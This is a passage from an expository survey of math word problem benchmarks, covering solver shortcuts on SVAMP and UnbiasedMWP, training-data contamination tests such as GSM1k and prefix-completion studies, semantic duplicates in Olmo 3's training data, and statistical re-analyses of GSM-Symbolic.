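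"Use every number" is also a shortcut, and it is worth testing for. But because a solver can fail SVAMP problems by taking this shortcut, a low score does not by itself show that the solver ignores the question or the word order. Jie and colleagues also noticed that no solution in SVAMP uses the same number twice or has a negative intermediate result. When they prevented their solver from considering expressions that broke these patterns, its accuracy improved.

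Patel and colleagues also added SVAMP problems to the training data, keeping all variants of a seed in the same fold. The best solver then reached about 65%, up about 21 points. The solvers had therefore struggled partly because they had rarely seen problems of this kind. With the added training, they may have learned to read more carefully or picked up habits that suit SVAMP, such as expecting one number to be irrelevant. Keeping variants together cannot rule out the second explanation, because the same writers applied the same nine edits in every fold.

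### Several questions about one story

Patel and colleagues scored each variant separately, so a solver that gave the same answer to every question about a story could still get credit for one of them. Yang and colleagues' expanded set, UnbiasedMWP, allows a stricter test because it has several questions for each story.

They generated possible solutions first, as arithmetic expressions, and wrote the questions afterwards. Some expressions combined any two numbers from the story, such as 304 - 255 in the one about tourists. Others came from changing the operators in all or part of the original solution. Annotators wrote a question for every expression that made sense in the story and dropped the rest. This turned 2,907 problems into 10,264, about 3.5 per story.

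Bert2Tree did worst on the new questions with the simplest expressions. After training on one question per story, it scored 53.1% on the original test problems plus new questions that changed the whole solution, but only 37.3% on the originals plus new questions that combined two numbers. The gap is partly because there are more two-number questions, which gives less weight to the original problems, where it scored 73.0%. But after training on all the questions, it scored 71.1% on the set with whole-solution changes and 82.4% on the set with two-number questions, so two-number questions are easy to learn, but training on one question per story had not prepared the solver for them.

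Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Analogy*, introduced group accuracy, which gives credit for a story only if the solver answers every question about it correctly. They used the same kind of solver as Bert2Tree and compared three sets of training problems. The results on UnbiasedMWP, in percent, were:

| Training problems | Accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One original question per story | 34.9 | 29.5 |
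| Automatically generated questions | 62.7 | 42.0 |
| Questions written by annotators | 78.4 | 64.0 |

A solver that ignores the question would have a group accuracy of zero, unless all the questions about some story had the same numerical answer. The solver trained on one question per story answered every question correctly for 59 of the 200 test stories, so it must have used the question for at least some of those stories.

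The first solver's correct answers are concentrated in certain stories, perhaps those with few questions or familiar ones. Each story has at least two questions, so if the correct answers were spread at random, the solver would get every question right in at most about 12% of stories (0.349 × 0.349). Its actual group accuracy is 29.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also give an example of a solver trained on Math23K that solves a problem but fails when asked only for an intermediate step, as MWP-BERT did with Mr. Wang's trip to school. They suggest the solver had seen a problem similar to the original in training.

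Zhou and colleagues also wrote a program to produce varied questions automatically. It uses rules to generate expressions, a neural network to write a question for each, and another solver to filter out problems whose answers look wrong. After training on Math23K problems expanded with these questions, the solver's accuracy on varied questions rose from 63.6% to 68.4%. Its accuracy on problems with the question removed fell from 69.4% to 48.1%, which they count as an improvement because the solver now depends more on the question.

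### Rewrites that should not change the answer

Kumar and colleagues tested whether solvers give the same answer when only the wording changes. Graph2Tree's accuracy on MAWPS fell from 83.7% to 35.6% when they moved the question to the front, and to 25.5% when they paraphrased the problems instead. On ASDiv-A, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 77.4% to 23.8%.

The paraphrasing method works in four steps:

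1. A language model writes seven paraphrases of each sentence.
2. A program discards paraphrases in which a number no longer belongs to the same person or object.
3. The program combines the remaining paraphrases and the original sentences into all possible versions of the problem.
4. It runs the solver on these versions and keeps one that makes the solver give a wrong or invalid equation.

A problem with three sentences can have up to 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, versions, and a solver fails if it gets any one of them wrong. The 25.5% is therefore a worst-case score and does not mean that Graph2Tree would solve only a quarter of the problems after an ordinary paraphrase. The figure for moving the question is not a worst-case score, because that method rewrites each problem once, without using the solver's output.

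The search also favors rewrites that have lost the original meaning, since solvers are especially likely to fail on them. Many of the 14% of rewrites that no longer had the original equation may therefore have been paraphrases. Kumar and colleagues removed faulty rewrites by hand but do not say whether they measured accuracy before or after doing so.

In one rewrite they list as invalid, a vase problem with 5 carnations and 5 roses becomes "If you had 5 and 5 roses". Some rewrites they list as valid are hardly better. In one original, a teacher has 7 worksheets to grade, grades 3 and receives another 4. In the paraphrase, her students are working on 7 questions, and "3 would be graded if she graded it." A person might well fail to recover the original problem from this wording, so a solver's error on it is not good evidence of a shortcut.

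Faulty rewrites cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. Suppose half of the rewrites from MAWPS were paraphrases and all the faulty ones were among them, making about 29% of the paraphrases faulty. If Graph2Tree got all of these wrong, its accuracy on the sound paraphrases would be 25.5 / 0.71, or about 36%. That is less than half its original accuracy, although the search for failures would account for some of the difference.

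Training on rewritten problems helped. Graph2Tree then solved 54.9% of the MAWPS problems with the question moved and 42.3% of the paraphrased ones. It improved more on the moved questions, perhaps because a change that always takes the same form is easier to learn.

In their later paper *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect*, Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2022) deleted random words, shuffled the sentences or shuffled the words, expecting accuracy to collapse. On MAWPS, Graph2Tree's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 77.3% with words deleted, 66.4% with sentences shuffled and 39.3% with words shuffled. On ASDiv-A, it fell from 82.7% to 56.7%, 60.7% and 34.6%, in the same order. The researchers were surprised that the model still solved so many problems, and suggested that it looks for short stretches of text that contain both keywords and numbers.

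Shuffling the words tests word order more directly than moving the question does, because it adds no new phrases. Graph2Tree loses 48 to 49 points, so it depends on order, although some of the loss may come from numbers that changed places.

In the later paper, the results labeled "question reordering" are probably for problems with the question removed. The text describes dropping the question, and the scores for Seq2Seq, 77.4% on MAWPS and 58.7% on ASDiv-A, are exactly those that Patel and colleagues reported for problems without questions. Graph2Tree's small drop under the same label, from 88.7% to 80.2% on MAWPS, therefore does not show that moving the question does little harm, and it does not contradict the large drop in the earlier paper.

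### Why a less diverse set can be harder

The solvers' low scores on SVAMP led to a dispute about what makes a good test set. Miao and colleagues argued that solvers score higher on sets with low lexical diversity, and proposed their measure of diversity for evaluating test sets. SVAMP scores 0.22 on this measure, compared with 0.26 for MAWPS and 0.50 for ASDiv-A. Yet the solvers did far worse on SVAMP than on the other two. Patel and colleagues concluded that lexical diversity is not a reliable measure of quality, and that variety in problem structure may matter more.

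Similar problems can inflate scores or expose shortcuts, depending on whether they share a solution. The diversity measure does not capture this because it compares only the text. In MathQA, the many problems about a train passing a pole share a solution, so copying it works. In SVAMP, a variant often resembles its seed but has a different solution. The seeds come from ASDiv-A, which the solvers trained on, so reusing the template of the most similar problem often gives a wrong answer.

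Another reason low diversity did not help the solvers on SVAMP is that the main experiment used it only as a test set. Its problems resemble one another mainly because each seed has about ten variants, and no solver could learn from one variant and apply that to the next.

*Competency Problems*, a paper on removing misleading patterns from language data, helps to explain how edits should affect a set. *Competency Problems* (2021) considers how often an edit changes the correct label, which for a word problem could be the operation. Suppose that a share p of the problems with a certain word need subtraction and the rest need addition. If an edit keeps the word and swaps the operation with probability s, whatever the original operation, the new share that needs subtraction is

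p' = p(1 - s) + (1 - p)s

Suppose 90% of the problems with "gave" need subtraction. Edits that never change the operation (s = 0) leave the share at 90%, so training on them doesn't weaken the shortcut. Edits that always change it (s = 1) reduce the share to 10%, so "gave" now predicts addition as strongly as it used to predict subtraction. Edits that change it half the time (s = 0.5) bring the share to 50%, and the word no longer helps a solver choose the operation.

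Roy and Roth's entropy measure showed that single words predict the operation as well in Perturb as in AllArith. A solver tested only on Perturb could therefore score well by learning the opposite of each old shortcut, without understanding the stories any better. Scoring each seed and its variant as a group, as Zhou and colleagues do with questions about the same story, would prevent this, because a solver that always subtracts or always adds would get one of the two wrong.

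The formula assumes that the edits are independent of the original operation and the wording. *Competency Problems* warns that human edits to language cannot realistically satisfy such assumptions, and recommends treating the result as a guideline. It advises editors to change the label about half the time and to check the edited data for new patterns. For example, a writer who turns subtraction into addition may keep replacing "gave" with "received", and a solver could learn to rely on "received".

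## Overlap between benchmarks and the training data of large language models

Patel and colleagues chose the training problems for their solvers, so they could check which ones resembled a test problem. Outsiders can seldom do this for a large language model, because most developers publish neither the pretraining text nor the fine-tuning examples. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller collection of chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions.

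A language model can be tested on a benchmark without first training on the benchmark's own training problems. The usual prompt for GSM8K includes only a few of them as examples. Near-duplicates therefore come from whatever training data the developers gathered, and no longer from splitting one collection into random folds. That data may include a web page with the test problems and their official solutions, a discussion of a single problem, or exercises generated in the style of the benchmark. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in this data. It can be worse than overlap between folds, because the model may have trained on the exact test problem together with its answer.

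### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

One way to look for contamination without access to the training data is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. A model that has learned to solve such problems should score about the same on both tests, while a model that has memorized the old problems should do worse on the new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), working at the data-labelling company Scale AI, wrote such a test for GSM8K, called GSM1k, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

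Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

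People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five, they picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a trial with 14 people, the average person solved 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k doesn't seem to be harder.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even models with a clear drop could solve new problems. For example, Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on GSM1k, but it still solved more than half of the problems.

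Memorization probably explains some of these losses. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have seen in training, and Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between the probability a model assigned to the GSM8K test problems and the size of its drop. The correlation is modest, and some models didn't fit it. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet the Llemma models showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral with one of the largest drops, assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with automatic feedback on the steps of its solutions, which may have revealed how to solve GSM8K problems without including their text. A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark by releasing whichever version scores highest on it.

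A model whose accuracy doesn't drop on new problems may still have been trained on the test problems, but be good enough to solve the new ones as well. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test problems from the training data for that model alone. The strongest models also have little room for a drop, since a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points by memorizing the old ones.

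These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Scale AI initially kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. It has marked its GSM1k leaderboard, *Math*, as deprecated since January 2025, and the data is now on Hugging Face in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository. A model trained today could therefore have GSM1k in its training data too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, accepts that the gaps are linked to exposure but notes that they differ between model families and don't rule out other explanations.

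### Completing a problem from its beginning

A more direct test is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark problem and check whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), mainly with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These problems are much harder than the primary-school arithmetic in GSM8K and ASDiv, so the results are evidence about how benchmarks leak into training data, but only indirect evidence about those two datasets.

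One problem in MATH-500 is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. The researchers gave two models the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2^24 appears. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, wrote out a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

Wu and colleagues report two scores. Exact completion is the share of problems for which the model reproduces the missing text perfectly. Answer accuracy is the share for which its continuation contains the right answer to the original problem. The results on MATH-500, in percent, were:

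| Share of the problem given | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered | Llama3.1-8B, completed | Llama3.1-8B, answered | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | | 72.2 | | 1.6 | 43.6 |
| 80% | 65.8 | 63.8 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 24.8 |
| 60% | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| 40% | 39.2 | 41.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.4 |

With 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes 54.6% of the problems and answers 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. The gap in completions is better evidence of memorization than the gap in answers. Llama3.1-8B answers only 1.6% of the whole problems correctly in this format, so its low accuracy on partial problems doesn't show how much it remembers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. With 60% of the text, it keeps about a third of its accuracy on whole problems,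 while Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps about three quarters.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also remember solutions. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. If all the correct answers came from problems it completed exactly, it solved 98% of those, compared with 72.2% of MATH-500 when it has the whole text. This is only a hint, because some of the correct answers probably came from problems it restored in slightly different words, and the problems it remembers may be easier than average.

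When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of the text of each problem in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. The low accuracy is weak evidence that the problems were absent from its training data, because the model solves only 7% of them even with the full text. The lack of completions is stronger evidence, since a model can repeat a memorized problem without being able to solve it. Two years of AIME, an annual American school competition, can be compared more closely. The model completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025, which the organizers set after the model's release.

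MinervaMath also predates the model, but the model completed only 1 of 272 problems from it, so an old benchmark hasn't necessarily leaked in the same way.

### How the prompt format changes the result

Wu and colleagues got the figures in the table by giving the models plain text. Many models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. With this template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer accuracy when given 60% of a problem's text fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Its accuracy on whole problems also fell, from 72.2% to 50.6%, so part of the loss has nothing to do with memory. But the model kept only 40% of its whole-problem accuracy when the text was incomplete, compared with 74% without the template.

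Plain text probably leads a model to continue the fragment as a document, while the chat template makes it look like a message that needs a reply. A researcher who tested only with the template would conclude that the same model remembered far less.

Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain a puzzling result from earlier research. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, had raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. It did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that the training helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized. On arithmetic expressions that they generated themselves, which no model could have seen, only correct rewards improved scores steadily.

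They also report that much of the gain has a simpler cause, since it only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the 72.2% it could already reach without the template. The new expressions also differ from MATH-500 in that they contain no story and often have long decimal answers, so contamination may not be the only reason random rewards failed on them.

The next generation of Qwen models gave similar results. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base, given only the first 80% of each problem's text, answered 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. The MATH-500 share was lower for smaller models, at 52.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 43.2% for 4 billion, 33.8% for 1.7 billion and 26.4% for 0.6 billion. Larger models may remember more, but they are also better at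 solving a problem once they have restored or guessed its ending.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B-Base solved none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from partial text. This is limited evidence about overlap with its training data, because the model solved only 1 of them even with the full text. Its completions of the missing text are more informative. Given 60% of the text, it restored the rest for 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and for none of the 2025 problems.

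Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are just good at completing questions in general. They gave the models 80% of each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 19.4% of the questions exactly and a Llama model completed 19.9%, so Qwen has no general advantage. Tu and colleagues regard successful completion as strong evidence of contamination, but acknowledge that the test can miss training items that have the same content in different words.

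### Recalling the missing text or guessing it

A model can answer an incomplete problem by recalling the missing text or the answer from its training data, or by guessing them from how problems with similar beginnings usually end. The solvers that worked without the question could rely on this kind of guess.

A model that completes "Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 to Mary. How many pens does Jack" with "have now?" may never have seen the problem, because almost anyone could guess those words. But nothing in the first 40% of the problem about perfect powers points to 2^24, so a model that writes exactly this number has almost certainly seen the problem before.

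In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often models pass the completion test by guessing the missing text rather than recalling it. The study covered seven open models and counted a problem as apparently memorized if the model's continuation overlapped strongly with the missing text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met this criterion on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most 8 words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Short endings are common in MATH-500, where 36% of the problems have 8 or fewer words left after a cut at 60%.

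Problems published after a model's training give a better estimate of the error. None of the seven models exactly completed any recent AIME problem when given the first 40% or 60% of its text. Given the first 80%, they completed 8.6% of the problems on average, and 6.2% of the 2026 problems, which are newer than all the models. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete after an 80% cut.

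Wu and colleagues' main result, exact completion of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of each problem's text, therefore holds up well. Many of the 17.8% that Llama3.1-8B completed from 80% of the text could be guesses, as could some of the answers in Tu and colleagues' test at 80%.

Anand also checked whether models from other families could complete the same problem, since that would suggest the ending is probably easy to predict. With such problems excluded, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to remember 11.4% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, about half of the original 22.6%. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the figure fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. This method also excludes some problems that models did memorize, because several families may have trained on the same web page.

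A model's failure to complete a problem is weak evidence that the problem wasn't in its training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it, completed only 2.6%. Wu and colleagues' figures for Qwen3 show a similar change. Qwen3-14B-Base and the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B both solved 74.0% of the problems when given the full text, but when given 60% of the text, the base model completed 43.6% and the fine-tuned model 7.4%. Fine-tuning can evidently suppress verbatim recall without lowering the benchmark score. It is unknown whether the fine-tuned model still benefits from what the earlier model memorized.

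The test may work even less well on commercial chat models. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave three leading models the first 35% of its longer questions. The models mostly refused to continue or wrote something quite different. The paper concludes that this is not strong evidence of memorization, but a model that refuses may still have memorized the question.

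*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small open models for recall of primary-school problems, using a contamination score called CoDeC. The score is the share of problems whose text a model assigns a lower probability when other problems from the same set come first. Seeing similar problems normally makes the next one easier to predict, so the opposite effect suggests that the model had already learned the text. On GSM8K, the scores ranged from 21.2% for Gemma-2-2B to 78.1% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. All four models scored zero on a version of GSM8K that gives the arithmetic operators new meanings.

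The paper concludes that GSM8K had partly leaked into the models' training data. But the altered version is an imperfect control, because its strange solutions would be hard to predict without an example. Reading one should help a lot whether or not the model had memorized the original. For short arithmetic word problems with predictable endings, it may be more useful to change the numbers or the question and check whether the model still gives the old answer.

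### Semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Completion tests check whether a model has memorized a particular text, but the model may have trained on the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published that data.

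A semantic duplicate is an item with the same content as a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a training item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general version of the same task also counts. They looked for semantic duplicates of items in four benchmarks, none of which consists of arithmetic word problems: MBPP (short Python programming tasks), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries in which the reader must identify the culprit), and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

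### How the researchers found the duplicates

The search covered all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, and had three steps:

1. An embedding model turned every training text and test item into a vector, so that texts with similar content had similar vectors.
2. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of the texts in each of five training datasets. From these they selected either the closest 100 or a random 100.
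3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each selected text was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model then checked the texts that it had accepted.

All the MBPP tasks and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. For example, one MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did the same thing with different code.

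Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But texts wrongly judged to be duplicates could also make the figures too high. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of texts, and its errors were independent, a problem with no duplicates among 100 texts would still have a 63% chance of being counted as having one. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. The second check should have removed many of these errors, but the CodeForces figure is still less certain than it looks. Such errors cannot explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the most similar texts for that set were duplicates.

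The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, an error the developers have since corrected. It found no duplicates of MuSR items.

Developers usually try to remove test items from their data by looking for long stretches of identical text, such as 13 words in a row. This removes few semantic duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and five methods together removed 10.9%. Seven methods together removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

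### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a separate benchmark with a related task. For MuSR, they made the semantic duplicates by writing a new story around the same chain of clues, sometimes changing details that didn't affect the solution.

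The accuracies, in percent, were as follows. Ranges cover different ways of making or choosing the training items.

| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuned on | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | Nothing | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
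| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | Nothing | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, HumanEval | Nothing | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, even on mysteries the model had seen no duplicates of. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, stayed about the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark.

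The flat score on the control benchmark, TrueDetective, is weak support for this interpretation. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it before the training, and random guessing would give about 24%. If the puzzles were too hard for the model, a real improvement in its reasoning might not have raised its score.

It is also unclear whether duplication itself caused the gain on the other half of the mysteries. For those, the duplicates were just practice problems of the same type, with good worked solutions. The comparison with similar texts doesn't settle this, because the researchers took those texts from fine-tuning data in which they found nothing like a MuSR mystery. A better control would be to train on newly invented mysteries with other chains of clues. If that helped as much, the cause would be practice with the format, which solvers also got when they were trained on four folds of MAWPS and tested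 on the fifth.

For MBPP, the gains did extend beyond the duplicated tasks. Semantic duplicates of half the tasks raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half, 7.2 points on the other half, and 11.7 points on HumanEval, a separate set of short Python tasks. The model seems to have learned something about writing Python functions that was useful beyond MBPP. Exact duplicates mostly helped on the duplicated tasks and didn't improve accuracy on HumanEval.

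Training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly improved its accuracy, and duplicates made with one method lowered it by almost 9 points. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data already included about half of the original puzzles.

### A smaller dose

A fine-tuning set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues tried a smaller share. About 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP task, which suggests a natural rate of

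0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR. In a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, they replaced 500 with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained three models on the set ten times over.

After training with duplicates, accuracy on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates was higher than after the same training without duplicates, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. More than half of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes, so the Qwen models provide clearer evidence of a gain.

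It is still debatable whether the amount of duplication was realistic. The rate comes from simple Python tasks, which many people write about, whereas the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. And although each mystery had only four duplicates, together they made up 5% of the training examples.

Primary-school word problems are probably closer to the Python tasks in this respect, because textbooks and websites contain so many of them. A model that has learned to multiply 3 letters per house by 8 houses can also multiply 6 eggs per box by 4 boxes. Under the study's definition, almost every exercise of this type could then count as a semantic duplicate of the others. For problems this simple, contamination is hard to distinguish from the ordinary practice that teaches a child or a model to multiply.

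## Changing names, numbers and clauses in problems given to language models

A model that has memorized the answer to a problem will probably fail when the numbers change, but one that calculates it should still be right. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), working mainly at Apple, applied this idea in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generating 50 variants from each. They concluded that language models probably match patterns instead of reasoning, and the paper reached a wide audience. Other researchers have since rechecked its statistics, numbers and most striking experiment.

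### How GSM-Symbolic makes its variants

In one seed problem, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The task is to find the number of balls in the tube, which is 62 - (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

To make a template, the researchers replaced the names and numbers with variables and listed the values each variable could take. They also set conditions, such as that a division must come out even, so that the answers were whole numbers. A program then drew values at random. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, which leaves 90 balls. The researchers read ten variants of each template, and later rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

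They also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers the cost to $18.

Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. (Programmers call an instruction that does nothing a "no-op".) In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

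### The results of 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples with step-by-step reasoning before every problem. These are the accuracies of five of them, in percent:

| Model | Seed problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
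| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names alone had less effect than new numbers. The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score. It lowered scores more than two extra clauses did for 13 of the 25 models, including all the strongest. The other 12, mostly small models, did worst with two extra clauses. Some models, but not others, did better when the eight solved examples were variants of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match problems to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps. On this view, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar remarks in its training data usually called for subtraction.

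For the strongest models, the evidence for this conclusion came almost entirely from the problems with irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview solved 94% of the problems with two more clauses that added calculation. The weaker models did much worse on these longer problems, but any solver that sometimes makes mistakes would be expected to do worse when a problem needs more calculation.

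### Whether the drops exceeded chance

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the seed problems and 82.1% on the variants. But there are only 100 seed problems, so its score on them is uncertain. A model with an 88% chance of solving each problem has a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. Scores from about 82% to 94% would therefore be unsurprising, and the variant score is just inside that range. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas give error bars that are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

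Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested all 25 differences in the published results and found only four statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and one Mistral model did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. The irrelevant clauses, however, caused a significant drop in every model.

Two of the four significant differences probably come from errors in the published table. For five models, the table gives the same GSM-Symbolic score for the base version and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Both versions of Gemma-7b are listed at 25.6%, although the base version scored 50% on the seed problems and the fine-tuned version 33%, so the base model appears to lose 24 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the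 base model and got 48.0% on the seeds and 47.7% on the variants. Llama3-8b, which had appeared to gain 14 points, lost 8 in their run.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who understands a problem can also solve it with different names. They care about whether a model is consistent across versions of a problem, and a model can be inconsistent even if its average score stays the same.

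In the new run of Gemma-7b, for example, the average barely changed, but the model solved some versions and missed others for 90 of the 100 templates. Occasional slips could explain part of this inconsistency, because each template has 51 versions, including the seed. A model with a 98% chance of solving each version would get all 51 right only 36% of the time (0.98^51).

### The 2026 re-evaluation

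Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the original models, all with downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + u(t) + b × V

Here u(t) is an adjustment for template t, V is 0 for a seed and 1 for a variant, and b is the effect of the new names and numbers. The equation was refitted 2,000 times, each time on a random resample of the templates, to estimate how much b could vary by chance.

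Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop. The last column of the table gives the p-value after a further adjustment for the size of the numbers. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edits had no effect.

| Model | Seeds, % | Variants, % | p-value | p-value, adjusted for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
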